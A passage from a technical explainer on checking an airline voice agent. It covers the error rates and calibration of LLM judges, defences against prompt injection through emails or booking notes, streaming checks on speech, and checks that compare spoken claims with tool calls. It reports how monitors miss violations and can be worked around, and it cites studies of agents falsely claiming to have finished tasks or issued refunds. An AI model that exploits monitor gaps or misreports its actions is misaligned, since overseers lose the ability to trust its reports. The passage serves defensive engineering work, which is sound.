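If 10% of steps break a rule and the judge misses 5% of violations, *qβ* is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Over 20 steps, the probability of no missed violation is 0.995<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.905, so about 9.5% of sessions contain at least one. To reduce this to 1%, the airline would need a judge that misses about 0.5% of violations. If a hostile caller got the agent to propose a violation at every step, a judge with a 5% miss rate would let at least one through in 64% of sessions.

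False blocks accumulate in the same way. With a 2% false-block rate and the same 20 steps, about 30% of sessions contain at least one.

Ray's formula assumes that each step is independent and that a block doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. Real errors tend to cluster, because a caller who finds a wording that works will probably use it again. The misses then fall in fewer sessions, with several in each. If the average rates are right, the share of affected sessions can't exceed *Hqβ*, or 10% in this example, however the errors are distributed.

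### Twenty-three judges on the same items

A 5% miss rate is an optimistic assumption for current judges. Ray tested 23 of them on the same 132 items from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated errands and planted attacks. The judges ranged from very small models to commercial ones, and included products sold as guardrails. Their AUCs were between .660 and .858.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. No judge was demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model with an AUC of .813. The judges may still have differed, since the test had so few items that it could typically detect only differences of about .10 or more.

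The items were instructions, not tool calls. Ninety-seven were ordinary user requests, counted as compliant, and 35 were attackers' goals, counted as violations. The judges had no conversation, tool results or arguments to read. An attacker's goal can look just like an ordinary request when nothing shows where it came from, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to items the judges had too little information to classify.

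The results were much better on a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, where three judges from one model family had AUCs of .92, .98 and .998, in order of size. A fourth, the smallest in the family, had an AUC of only .53. The set was built for the study, so its calls were probably easier, and the contrast shows how much an AUC depends on the items.

Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, shows the same dependence. It caught 85% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of AgentDojo's attack goals, with false-block rates of 9% and 10% respectively. An airline that buys such a product still has to test it on the airline's own rules.

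### Setting the threshold from known violations

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The airline collects *n* replies known to break R4, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate *δ*, it multiplies *n* + 1 by *δ*, rounds down to a whole number *k*, and uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold.

With 19 known violations and a target miss rate of 10%, (19 + 1) × 0.10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. The 19 scores divide the scale into 20 gaps, and the score of a new violation of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of them. The judge misses the violation only if its score falls into one of the two gaps below the threshold, which has a 10% chance of happening. This holds for any judge, however bad, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

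To keep the guarantee, the check has to block more when the judge is bad or there are too few examples. If *k* rounds down to zero, no threshold can guarantee the target, and the check has to block everything. This happened to all 23 of Ray's judges at a 5% target. He used half of the 35 violations for calibration and the other half for testing, and even 18 examples give only 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. A perfect judge would have failed too, but 19 examples would have been enough to set a threshold.

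At a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score among the calibration examples, so a single violation that looked harmless could lower it. With Gemma-2-9B, the check missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the compliant items. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but with so few items the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%.

The share of compliant cases blocked was far lower on the 60 tool calls. At the 10% target, a judge with 7 billion parameters blocked 3% of compliant calls, while one with 3 billion blocked 58%.

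Long sessions need many more examples. The simplest way to keep the chance of any miss in 20 steps below 10% is to divide the target by 20, which leaves 0.5% per step. The airline would then need at least 199 known violations to set any threshold. It could avoid the division by calibrating on whole sessions, but then it would have to label them.

The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble the ones used for calibration. If the airline calibrated on advice about flying after surgery and callers start asking about pregnancy, the 10% may no longer hold. The 10% is also an average over all violations, so the judge could miss one type every time and still meet the target.

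### Whether judges notice who gave the instruction

An action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. A user's request to send a payment is ordinary, but the same request inside an email may be an attack. Ray built 123 pairs of test cases to test whether judges use this difference. Both cases in a pair contained the same proposed call and the same two pieces of text, one of which was an instruction to make the call. In the first case, the instruction came from the user and the other text from a tool's output. In the second, he swapped the sources.

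The measure was how often the judge gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score, with ties counting half. A judge that ignored the source would get .500, and the smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, got the same. The 3-billion-parameter judge got .561, because it gave both versions the same score in 108 of the 123 pairs. The 7-billion-parameter judge got .967.

So a fairly small model can take into account where an instruction came from when the input labels the source clearly. But the test measured only which version scored higher, so a judge could score both below the threshold, allow both calls, and still get a perfect result. Real transcripts are also longer and messier than these pairs.

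### Keeping outside text away from the judge

A judge can miss more violations if it reads text from outside, such as an email or a web page. One defence is to withhold that text from the judge. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a design for assistants that watch a user's shared screen. An output guard compares each reply with the policy before the reply appears. The guard never receives the text on the screen or what anyone said, so an instruction on the screen cannot influence it directly.

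There is little evidence that this isolation helps. The guard in the released software uses fixed patterns instead of a model, and the researchers didn't measure the effect of isolation separately. They tested the system on 11 synthetic scenes they wrote themselves. The guard on its own prevented every leak in the replies, but it did so by blocking ten of the 11. The complete system, which also removes sensitive text before the assistant reads it, reached the intended result in all 11.

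Isolation would also be a serious problem for the airline, because a judge that received only R4 and "Most people are fine by then" would be missing the fact that the caller had asked about surgery. The experiment that removed the dialogue from the input to PolicyGuard's judge suggests how badly a judge can perform without such context.

Other designs remove only part of the context. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges for agents that test computer security, compares five options for what the judge sees. Two withhold all tool output, and the fullest gives the judge everything the human graders saw. The judge in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, according to notes by samsen-knowledge, so that the agent can't argue the judge into agreeing. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a filter that labels each piece of incoming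 text with its source and applies stricter thresholds to less trusted sources.

The airline could give its judge the conversation and the structured fields of a booking, such as dates and amounts, and leave out free-text notes that a passenger or travel agent may have written. This won't protect the judge from a manipulative caller, because it has to read the caller's words to apply R4.

A check can also work without the judge once outside text arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that a planted instruction can't cause a forbidden call if, before the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool the instruction could use. The proof covers instructions that need only a single call. The rule is deterministic, but it can stop the agent from doing its job. If booking notes count as untrusted, the airline's agent would lose `issue_refund`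 as soon as it looked up a booking. Removing the notes from the lookup's result would avoid this.

### Code first, then the judge

Claude Code combines fixed rules with a judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company did this because people who have to approve every command eventually stop reading them. The notes by samsen-knowledge describe three tiers. Tools on a safe list run without the judge's approval, as do edits to the project's own files, which version control can undo. Riskier actions go to the judge, which first gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only about those it flags.

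The second stage shows the trade-off in a deployed product. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's figures:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the calls that the first has flagged, so it can release a call but can't block one that the first stage allowed. As a result, false blocks fell and misses rose. Google instead requires a call to pass both of its checks, so adding the second can only increase the number of violations caught and the number of compliant calls blocked.

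The miss rate also depends heavily on which cases are tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test built from deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which permitted and forbidden targets lay side by side. Claude Code let through 115 of 142 violations, or 81%. Among high-risk actions, the ones the judge examines, it still missed 70%. Anthropic's 17% came from cases that had occurred in practice, so the results don't contradict each other. A fair assessment also compares the judge with people clicking "approve", and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports fewer harmful actions with the judge.

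In Claude Code, the fixed rules mostly allow actions that seem safe. If they wrongly allow an action, the judge never checks it. The airline's fixed rules should block actions instead. Ray recommends turning every rule that code can decide into an exact check and using a judge only for the rest. The counter for R2 would run first and stop a $250 refund, and the judge could not override it. Code would also block `lookup_booking` until `verify_caller` returns a match. The judge would then handle R4 and the parts of R1 and R3 that depend on wording.

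This division reduces the harm from the judge's errors even if the judge gets no better. If code can catch four-fifths of the violations in the earlier example, the share of steps with a violation that only the judge can catch falls from 10% to 2%. If the judge still misses 5% of those, the share of 20-step sessions with a missed violation falls from 9.5% to about 2%.

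## Checking speech while it is being produced

A judge that enforces R4 often needs a few tenths of a second to check a draft reply, and by then a voice agent could have said its first words. The airline can make the caller wait for the verdict, let the agent start talking and cut it off if the judge rejects the reply, or let the agent finish and have it correct any violation on its next turn.

Suppose a caller asks whether she can fly ten days after an operation. The agent's model writes this reply, whose first sentence breaks R4:

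> Most people are fine to fly ten days after an operation. You could ask for an aisle seat so you can stretch your legs.

### Waiting for the verdict

In blocking mode, the harness sends the text to the judge and passes it to the speech synthesiser only after the judge approves it. The caller hears none of the medical advice, but she waits in silence until the judge returns a verdict.

ElevenLabs, which sells a platform for voice agents, lets companies write rules for such a judge in plain language. One example in its *Guardrails* is that a healthcare receptionist should not give medical advice. A small model checks every reply against the rule and blocks or allows it. In June 2026, when the feature was still in alpha, ElevenLabs said the check added 200 to 500 milliseconds of delay. After blocking a reply, the platform ends the call or has the agent try again.

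Its competitor Retell swaps a flagged reply for a harmless placeholder before the agent speaks, and the call continues. Retell's *Guardrails*, as of November 2026, gives the added delay as about 50 milliseconds. The check is probably faster because it looks for a fixed list of topics instead of applying a rule the customer wrote. One of the nine topics for agent replies is regulated professional advice (legal, medical or financial), which is close to R4. None of the nine would help with R1, R2 or R3. Neither company's guide gives a miss rate or a false-block rate.

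### Cutting the agent off

In streaming mode, the agent starts speaking while the judge is still working. This is the default for ElevenLabs's custom rules, and the company recommends it for voice because blocking can be less predictable there. Streaming adds no delay, but some audio, often less than 500 milliseconds, can get out before a block.

That figure is close to the delay in blocking mode because the judge needs about the same time in both modes. In streaming mode, the caller hears the agent during that time instead of silence. At an ordinary speaking rate, half a second is about one word. The verdict doesn't always arrive that quickly, though, and a slower one lets more speech through.

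The bigger drawback of ElevenLabs's streaming mode is that a block can only end the call. A caller who asked an innocent question hears "Most" and then the call ends, so false blocks do much more harm than in blocking mode. With the 2% false-block rate from the earlier example, the platform would wrongly hang up on about 30% of callers.

OpenAI's kit for building agents can stop a spoken reply without ending the call. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, which covers the JavaScript version as of April 2026, the check runs by default on the transcript every 100 characters and again when it is complete. Developers can change the interval or check only the complete transcript. OpenAI notes that speaking a text usually takes longer than generating it, so the check can often stop a bad sentence before the caller hears it. OpenAI's *Guide* to the Python version, which was in beta in February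 2026, gives the same default of 100 characters.

Stopping the model doesn't always stop the sound. If the application connects over WebRTC, the usual choice in a browser, the connection clears any audio that is waiting to play. Over a WebSocket, which is common on servers, the application has to stop its own playback when it receives the interruption event. Otherwise, the caller still hears everything in the buffer, even though the check worked. In the Python version, a failed check raises an exception in OpenAI's text agents but not in its voice agents, so error-handling code copied from a text agent would never run.

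### Correcting the next turn

The third arrangement adds an observer, a second model that reads the conversation in the background. In *How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails*, Parmelee (2026) builds one with LiveKit's software for a ride-share company's support line. Each time the caller finishes speaking, the observer receives the caller's last ten turns and checks them for five kinds of trouble, such as threats or an emergency. Meanwhile, the agent answers as usual. If the observer finds something, it adds an instruction to the agent's context, which the agent's model reads before its next reply.

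An observer can't prevent the agent from saying something in the current turn. If the agent gives medical advice, the caller hears all of it, and the observer can only have the agent retract it afterward, if the caller hasn't hung up.

Parmelee's sample code would not detect the advice, because it filters out everything except the caller's words. The airline could easily remove that filter, and should, because all four of its rules concern the agent's behaviour.

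The sample also lets the conversation go on unchecked if the observer's request fails or its answer is unreadable. It adds each type of instruction only once per call, so an agent that ignores an instruction doesn't get it again.

An observer can use a slower and better model because nobody waits for it. Parmelee uses gpt-4.1 as the observer and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini for the conversation. An observer suits problems that build up over several turns, such as a caller who keeps changing one detail to find out which part of her identity check failed. It is useful alongside a check that can stop a sentence, but is a poor replacement for one.

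### How many words the caller hears

How much gets out in streaming mode depends on a race between the text and the voice. The example reply makes it possible to work this out, with a few assumptions:

- The model writes 30 words per second, or roughly 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce).
- The agent speaks 2.5 words per second, or 150 per minute.
- The caller hears the first word 0.3 seconds after the model starts writing.
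- The judge takes 0.3 seconds, recognises the violation at the first check that contains the whole sentence, and playback then stops at once.

With OpenAI's default, the first check comes after 100 characters, or 21 words into the reply. At 30 words per second, the model takes 0.7 seconds to write them, and the judge takes another 0.3, so the verdict arrives after 1.0 second. By then the agent has been speaking for 0.7 seconds at 2.5 words per second and has said about 1.8 words, so the caller hears "Most people" and then silence.

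In general, if the check starts after *w* words, the model writes *g* words per second, the judge takes *d* seconds, playback starts after *s* seconds, the agent speaks *r* words per second, and *p* harmless words come first, the caller hears

*r*(*w*/*g* + *d* − *s*) − *p*

words of the forbidden sentence. (If the result is negative she hears none, and she can't hear more than the sentence contains.) The table changes one assumption at a time. The forbidden sentence has 11 words.

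| Case | Verdict after | Forbidden words heard |
|---|---|---|
| First check at 100 characters | 1.0 s | 1.8 |
| First check at the end of the first sentence | 0.7 s | 0.9 |
| One check, on the complete reply (25 words) | 1.1 s | 2.1 |
| One check, on a complete reply of 100 words | 3.6 s | 8.3 |
| Model writes half as fast | 1.7 s | 3.5 |
| Judge takes 1 second | 1.7 s | 3.5 |
| Transcript arrives no faster than the speech | 8.7 s | all 11 |

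The last row shows how much streaming mode depends on the transcript arriving before the audio plays. If a speech-to-speech model delivered its transcript only as fast as the audio, the agent would finish saying the forbidden sentence long before the first check.

The position of the medical sentence in the reply matters even more than the speed of the judge. If the agent starts with the advice about the aisle seat, it doesn't reach the medical sentence until 5.9 seconds after the model starts writing. A check on the complete reply finishes after 1.1 seconds, so the caller hears none of the medical sentence. Almost all the risk is therefore in the first few words of a reply. The airline could reduce this risk by starting replies with a short fixed phrase, such as "Thanks for asking about that", which needs no check and takes two seconds to say.

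Counting words can understate the harm. In the example, three and a half words are "Most people are" and half of "fine", which already tells the caller what she wanted to know. With R1, a single word such as "Friday" can be the entire disclosure.

Blocking the complete reply avoids all this, but under the same assumptions it delays the first word by 1.1 seconds, and by 3.6 seconds for a reply of 100 words. Most of that delay comes from waiting for the model to finish writing. The airline can avoid most of the wait by checking and releasing the reply one sentence at a time. The first sentence is ready after 11 / 30 + 0.3 ≈ 0.7 seconds. The agent then takes 4.4 seconds to say it, which is long enough to write and check the next one. The caller waits only at the start and hears only sentences that the judge has approved.

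### Token, sentence or whole reply

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to check a model's text sentence by sentence before the user sees it. The text collects in a hidden buffer. At the end of each sentence or similar chunk, the judge reads the user's request and everything the model has written so far, and the system shows the chunk only if it passes. The model keeps writing during each check.

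Yu and colleagues simulated the timing of checks that take 36 milliseconds each, using replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. If the model stopped for every check, the delays would add up to 576 milliseconds. If it kept writing during the checks, the total delay fell to 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because writing a ten-token chunk took longer than checking the previous one. Speech allows far more time for each check, since an agent needs about three seconds to say ten tokens.

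Across five benchmarks of harmful text, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences. It also flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point. The 90.5% counts sentences from the start of the reply rather than from the first unsafe one, so it can include replies flagged after users would have seen harmful text. For example, if the first sentence is harmful and SentGuard flags the reply only after the second, the reply still counts as detected within two sentences, even though the system has already released the harmful one.

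A judge can also check every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a streaming model that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe as it appears. Labels can change briefly from one token to the next, so the system acts only when two tokens in a row are labelled controversial or unsafe.

To train the streaming version, the Qwen Team had to find the exact token at which a reply becomes unsafe. They cut unsafe replies off at different points and had several language models continue them. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text up to that point was unsafe on its own. The team marked the first token that met both conditions as the boundary. The streaming version scored about two points lower than a version that reads complete replies on F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false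 alarms.

People marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies, and in about 86% of them the streaming model's first flag fell in that sentence. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) ran the model's largest version (8 billion parameters) on the same replies and counted a flag as on time if it came before the marked sentence ended. The model flagged 89.9% of the replies on time and 2.2% late, and never flagged the other 7.9%.

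The end of the sentence is rather late for text on a screen, since the user may have read most of it, but it is a good standard for speech. In the worked example, the model finishes writing the first sentence before the caller hears anything. But Kavumba and colleagues also report that the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of these replies, and that is where streaming mode has the least time to react.

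Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) builds the judge into the agent's own model. A small added component reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and turns them into a risk score. This avoids running a second large model, and it reduced the throughput of a 122-billion-parameter model by only about 1% to 2%. Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. The method requires access to those activations, so the airline couldn't use it with a voice model that it rents from OpenAI.

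For a phone agent, the sentence seems to be the best unit to check. Checking every token catches a problem only a fraction of a second sooner, which matters little when the voice is several seconds behind the text. Checking only the complete reply either makes the caller wait longer or lets the caller hear more before the check. A sentence also gives the judge a complete statement to evaluate, which matters a lot.

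### Why half a sentence misleads a judge

A judge that checks an agent's speech as it is produced has to score sentences before they are complete. "You should stop taking" could continue with "your blood thinners before the flight", which is dangerous advice, or with "calls once the cabin doors close", which is harmless. The judge has to give both the same score at the word "taking", so blocking there could stop a harmless instruction, and waiting could let the agent give the dangerous one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that stops a text at the words "how to overdose" although the text is about preventing overdoses. A judge can just as easily make the opposite mistake and allow a harmful sentence because it opens with harmless words such as "Most people are fine".

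Judges trained on complete replies handle fragments badly. Yu and colleagues ran several of them on SentGuard's own test set, checking each reply again after every new sentence, and measured the share of safe replies flagged at any point. WildGuard flagged 45% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. SentGuard flagged about 5%, based on its published average. Repeated checking partly explains the high rates, because each additional check of a safe reply is another chance for a false alarm. SentGuard also had an advantage because its training data was built the same way as the test set.

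Training on partial replies also helps with detection. On another benchmark, WildGuardTest, a version of SentGuard trained only on complete replies caught 54% of unsafe replies after one sentence. Adding partial replies to the training raised this to 83%.

A judge can also try to predict how harmful the finished reply is likely to be, as Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard does. To produce its training data, they took the beginnings of replies and had four language models each write four continuations of every beginning. Another judge scored how harmful each of the 16 results was, from 0 to 1, and they trained StreamGuard to predict the average. StreamGuard can therefore flag "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear.

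The version with 8 billion parameters was on time for 92.6% of the 813 unsafe replies and missed 4.9%, somewhat better than the Qwen model of the same size. Its false-block rate on harmless replies with alarming vocabulary was 4.5%, about the same as the Qwen model's 4.6%. Training it on the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average raised its on-time rate to 95.1%, but also raised its false-block rate to 6.8%.

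People may reasonably object to blocking an agent for something it hasn't said yet. StreamGuard also bases its forecasts on how four general-purpose models would continue a reply. An airline's agent with instructions never to give medical advice might finish a sentence quite differently from those models, perhaps with "but please ask your doctor". The airline would need to test the forecasts on its own agent's replies before relying on them.

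Wang, Shen and colleagues use a prediction of how the text will continue only to confirm or overrule an alarm. A small, fast model labels each token. When it flags one, a second copy of that model, with extra training, writes a likely continuation, reasons about the whole text, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

They tested this on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, with GPT-4o writing the replies and GPT-5 grading whether each refusal was unnecessary. FreoStream led to unnecessary refusals 7.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the Qwen streaming model it builds on. The second verdict accounts for almost all of the improvement, because without it the rate was 28.7%. Attacks that tried to trick GPT-4o into harmful replies succeeded only slightly more often with the second verdict (12.5%) than without it (12.0%).

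This design is harder to use with speech because the agent keeps talking while the second model reasons, which can take up to 1,024 tokens. If the reasoning takes two seconds, the caller hears five more words. The harness could avoid this by holding back the next sentence whenever the fast judge raises an alarm.

Published false-block rates also vary widely, even for a single judge. For the Qwen streaming model with 8 billion parameters, Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.6%; Wang, Shen and colleagues measured 11.4% with GPT-4o; and Alibaba measured 0.45%. The three teams used different sets of harmless replies. In Alibaba's tests, the streaming version flagged fewer harmless replies than the version that reads complete ones (0.45% compared with 1.63%). The streaming version also had a lower average F1 on the benchmarks with unsafe replies (0.830 compared with 0.866), so it was probably missing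 more violations.

None of these figures measures how well a judge would enforce R4 for the airline. The Qwen Team's list of harms includes violence, crime, self-harm and the disclosure of personal data, but it has no category for ordinary medical advice. "Most people are fine to fly ten days after an operation" may well count as safe under that list. The airline would have to use a judge that accepts a rule written in words, as ElevenLabs's does, or train one on its own examples.

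### What a transcript leaves out

All the judges described so far read text. A transcript leaves out tone, emphasis and background noise, and it may contain the wrong words. If the agent says "fifty dollars" and the transcript has "fifteen", the check approves a sentence the caller never heard.

This is less of a danger in a cascade, because the synthesiser reads out the text that the check approved, although it can still mispronounce a number or a name. With a speech-to-speech model, the check relies on a transcript that accompanies the audio, so it is reliable only to the extent that the two match. The transcript of the caller's speech is even less reliable. OpenAI warns developers to treat it as a rough guide, since the model works from the audio and may have understood something else. A judge could then read that the caller had surgery fifty days ago, while the agent answers as if it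 were fifteen.

Some newer models can judge audio directly. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested six of them on spoken conversations. They made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 harmless dialogues by having GPT-4o rewrite a single turn in each version. The unsafe turns covered eight categories and five levels of severity, and a synthesiser spoke them in the original speaker's voice. The models received the audio, the transcript or both, and rated each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

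The main measure, sensitivity, is the smallest drop in average rating from the safe dialogues to any of the unsafe severity levels. Suppose a judge gives safe dialogues an average of 0.90 and the five unsafe levels averages of 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Its sensitivity is only 0.05, because it rates the mildest unsafe dialogues almost as high as the safe ones.

Ivry and Watanabe found that audio contained evidence missing from the words alone. But giving a judge both audio and transcript didn't always help, because some models mostly followed the text, and in others the two inputs interfered with each other. Judge prompts that were best at detecting unsafe turns blurred the difference between mild and severe ones, while prompts that ranked severity well were not very sensitive to mild cases.

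The benchmark can't show how much tone alone matters, because GPT-4o changed the words of every unsafe turn along with the emotion. A cleaner test would use the same sentence spoken in a friendly tone and in a threatening one. The judges also rated complete recordings, so the results don't show whether they could keep up with a live call. Five human raters with both audio and text also made mistakes, recognising 97% of the unsafe dialogues in a sample but flagging 15% of the safe ones.

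An audio judge is probably not worth the trouble for the airline yet. The airline's rules cover information, money and advice, so whether the agent follows them depends mostly on its words. Tone would matter more to a company worried about its agent sounding hostile or mocking. The airline would get more from running a separate speech recogniser on a sample of its agent's audio and comparing the result with the transcripts its checks used.

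### What each voice design lets a check intercept

The choice between a cascade and a speech-to-speech model largely determines which of these arrangements the airline can use.

| What the check should intercept | Cascaded pipeline | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's words, before the model answers | Text is available first | Transcript may arrive after the reply has begun |
| A tool call | Harness can hold it | Harness can hold it if the tool runs there or needs approval |
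| The agent's reply | Harness can hold, replace or release it by the sentence | Application must hold back the audio or cut it off |

A developer using OpenAI's kit can partly avoid the problem with the caller's words by changing a setting so that the model doesn't answer automatically. The application can then inspect what the caller said before requesting a reply. But the caller has to wait for the transcript and the inspection, which loses some of the speed that makes speech-to-speech models attractive.

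Tool calls are easy to check in both designs because the application can require approval before each one runs. For tools that run in the application, OpenAI's kit also lets the application make a decision last for the rest of the session. That would be a serious mistake with `issue_refund`, since approving a $50 refund would also approve every later refund in the session, whatever the amount.

An airline with a speech-to-speech model can still check the agent's reply sentence by sentence if the audio passes through a relay that the airline controls. The relay holds the audio of each sentence until the judge has approved the matching part of the transcript. The speech has no gaps as long as the model produces audio faster than the agent speaks it. The airline could also set OpenAI's realtime model to return only text and use its own synthesiser to speak it. The model would still hear the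 caller directly, and the harness could hold back each sentence as it would in a cascade. However, the agent would lose the model's own voice, and the synthesiser would add a delay.

OpenAI's kit doesn't retain a final transcript of a reply that an interruption has cut short. If the airline relies on cutting replies off, it should therefore save the pieces of the transcript as they arrive, together with the point at which playback stopped. Otherwise, if a caller complains about medical advice, the airline can't tell how much of it the caller heard.

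## Checking a spoken reply and its actions together

A check on what the agent says and a check on what it does can both work correctly while the agent breaks R3. Suppose a caller asks for $180 back, and the agent replies "I've refunded your $180" without calling `issue_refund`. The check on tool calls has nothing to examine. The check on speech receives a polite sentence that contains no medical advice or booking details and would be true on many other calls. Both checks allow the turn, so the caller expects a refund that the agent never issued.

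The agent can also make the refund and then ask only whether the customer needs anything else. The amount is under the cap and the question is harmless, so both checks allow this turn too.

| | A refund went through | No refund went through |
|---|---|---|
| Reply claims a refund | True claim | Breaks R3 |
| Reply doesn't mention a refund | Caller doesn't know about the money | Nothing to report |

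A speech check can determine only the row, and an action check only the column. No row or column is wrong by itself, so enforcing R3 requires a check that receives both the reply and the trace. It must match every completed action the reply claims with a successful call in the trace. R3 doesn't forbid issuing a refund without mentioning it, but the airline may want to forbid that too, because a caller who isn't told about the refund may call back and ask for it again.

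### How often the two come apart

Meyer and colleagues found 27 mismatches in bank agents. About half were claims without tool evidence, four contradicted a result that a tool had returned, and nine announced something too early or misdescribed the account. A check that only looks for a tool call with the right name could miss the four contradictions, so a check also needs to read the tool results.

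Users of other kinds of agents report the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, found 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported what it had done.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often text agents on τ²-bench failed a task but claimed success. The agents failed 393 of 1,797 airline runs and claimed success in 45% of those failures, or about one in ten of all runs. Advani identified the claims by phrases in the agent's last message, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of these labels in a sample. Some agents may have done what they claimed but failed the task in another way.

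He also asked five language models to judge from the record whether the agent had completed the task. The best AUC was 0.64, not much better than guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, but when it flagged a tenth of all runs, half the flags were false alarms. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

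*Why a Frontier Model Isn't Enough* (Parikh, 2026) offers an explanation from Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents talk to patients by phone. A judge asked whether the agent made any mistake faces the same problem as the agent, so it has the same error rate. The company found that a judge helps only if it answers a narrower question or is a stronger, usually slower, model. For R3, the narrower question is whether a particular claim matches a particular successful tool call.

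### The in-car harness, step by step

Bouchekir and colleagues' in-car assistant puts its reply and tool calls in a single draft, so one check can compare them.

On the first turn of a conversation, a language model compiles the written policy into rules. Each rule specifies a type (such as prohibition, confirmation or automatic action), the tools that trigger it, and a requirement. Rules that depend on the state of the car also get an executable form, which names a tool for reading the state, a field, a threshold and the call that would fix a violation. If that call has invalid arguments, the harness drops the call and treats the rule as advice. The harness caches the rules under a hash of the policy text, so each version of the policy is compiled only once.

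The harness then scans the driver's message and adds each request to a ledger. "Turn on the air conditioning and take me home" adds two entries. The model drafts its turn, but the driver hears nothing and no tool runs yet.

If the draft would change something in the car and voting is switched on, the harness samples several drafts from the same prompt and keeps the set of tool calls that occurs most often. This removes occasional mistakes but not those the model usually makes. Voting compares only the tool calls, so it can't detect a false claim in the reply.

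The draft then goes through 25 fixed checks and an engine that works out which actions the policy still requires. The engine starts from the latest reading of the car's state and applies every later action, including those in the draft. If the draft would open all the windows to 50% with the air conditioning on, the engine predicts the violation and returns the calls needed to close them. Any definite finding sends the draft back to the model. Uncertain findings go to a judge, which can confirm or discard them but can't add its own or overrule a definite one.

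The test of claims, one of the fixed checks, accepts a claim if either the trace or the draft contains a matching call. The ledger adds the driver's requests to the comparison, so "All done" should fail if the driver also asked for a route home and the agent never set one.

When a draft passes, or the rounds of revision run out, the harness removes any markup that can't be read aloud, sends the tool calls to the car and releases the reply.

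The published algorithm has three gaps that matter more for payments than for windows. If a revised draft still has definite findings after the last round, the model gets one more attempt, and the harness releases the result without checking it. If a fixed check crashes, the harness continues as if the check had found nothing. And a claim passes if the call it refers to is in the same draft, even though that call may still fail.

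### What the evaluation measured

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the harness, running Claude Opus 4.8, in a competition based on *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), where a language model simulates a driver and the agent has 58 tools and must follow 19 policies. *TRACE* (2026), which describes another agent tested on the benchmark, reports that the driver and agent exchange text messages, so the results include no speech-recognition errors.

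Matveev (2026), in *Policy as Code*, describes a rival entry that builds fixed policies into the tools. The function that opens a window, for example, checks the air conditioning itself. The organisers gave each entry 30 hidden tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Entry | Solved every time | Solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 15 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 54 of 90 |
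| Bouchekir and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 60 of 90 |
| Matveev, GPT-5.5 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 60 of 90 |

The in-car harness solved four more tasks than the baseline when counting tasks solved at least once, but only one more when counting tasks solved on every attempt. It solved eight tasks on some attempts but not all, compared with five for the baseline. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that the checks are stable but the model writes a different draft on each attempt, and that the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers the task. A difference of one task in 30 could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't say which model the baseline used.

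It also doesn't measure what each part of the harness contributes. It reports no run with the ledger, the voting or the test of claims removed, and it doesn't count the false claims that the test caught. The case for comparing replies with actions therefore rests on the reasoning behind it and on how often agents make false claims, not on these scores.

With the checks, each attempt used 362,000 tokens and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 82,000 tokens and 3.2 seconds for the baseline. A caller would probably hang up during a 19-second silence.

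Matveev's entry closes one of the gaps in the in-car harness. When a tool call that changes something fails, the harness records the tool and its target for the rest of the turn, so that the reply can't claim success. The harness also adds anything the policy requires the agent to mention, such as a toll road on the route, if the reply leaves it out. The airline could use the same mechanism to make sure callers hear about every refund.

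### One airline turn through the same steps

Suppose a verified caller, customer 4471, says the airline cancelled her flight. She wants a refund of her $180 fare and the $15 she paid for a seat. She has had no other refunds today.

The airline compiled its policy before the call, but R2 doesn't fit the in-car engine. That engine predicts an action's effect by setting a value to the action's argument, which is correct for a window position but not for a running total. After a $120 refund, it would predict that another $90 refund brings the total to $90 instead of $210, so the airline keeps its own counter for R2.

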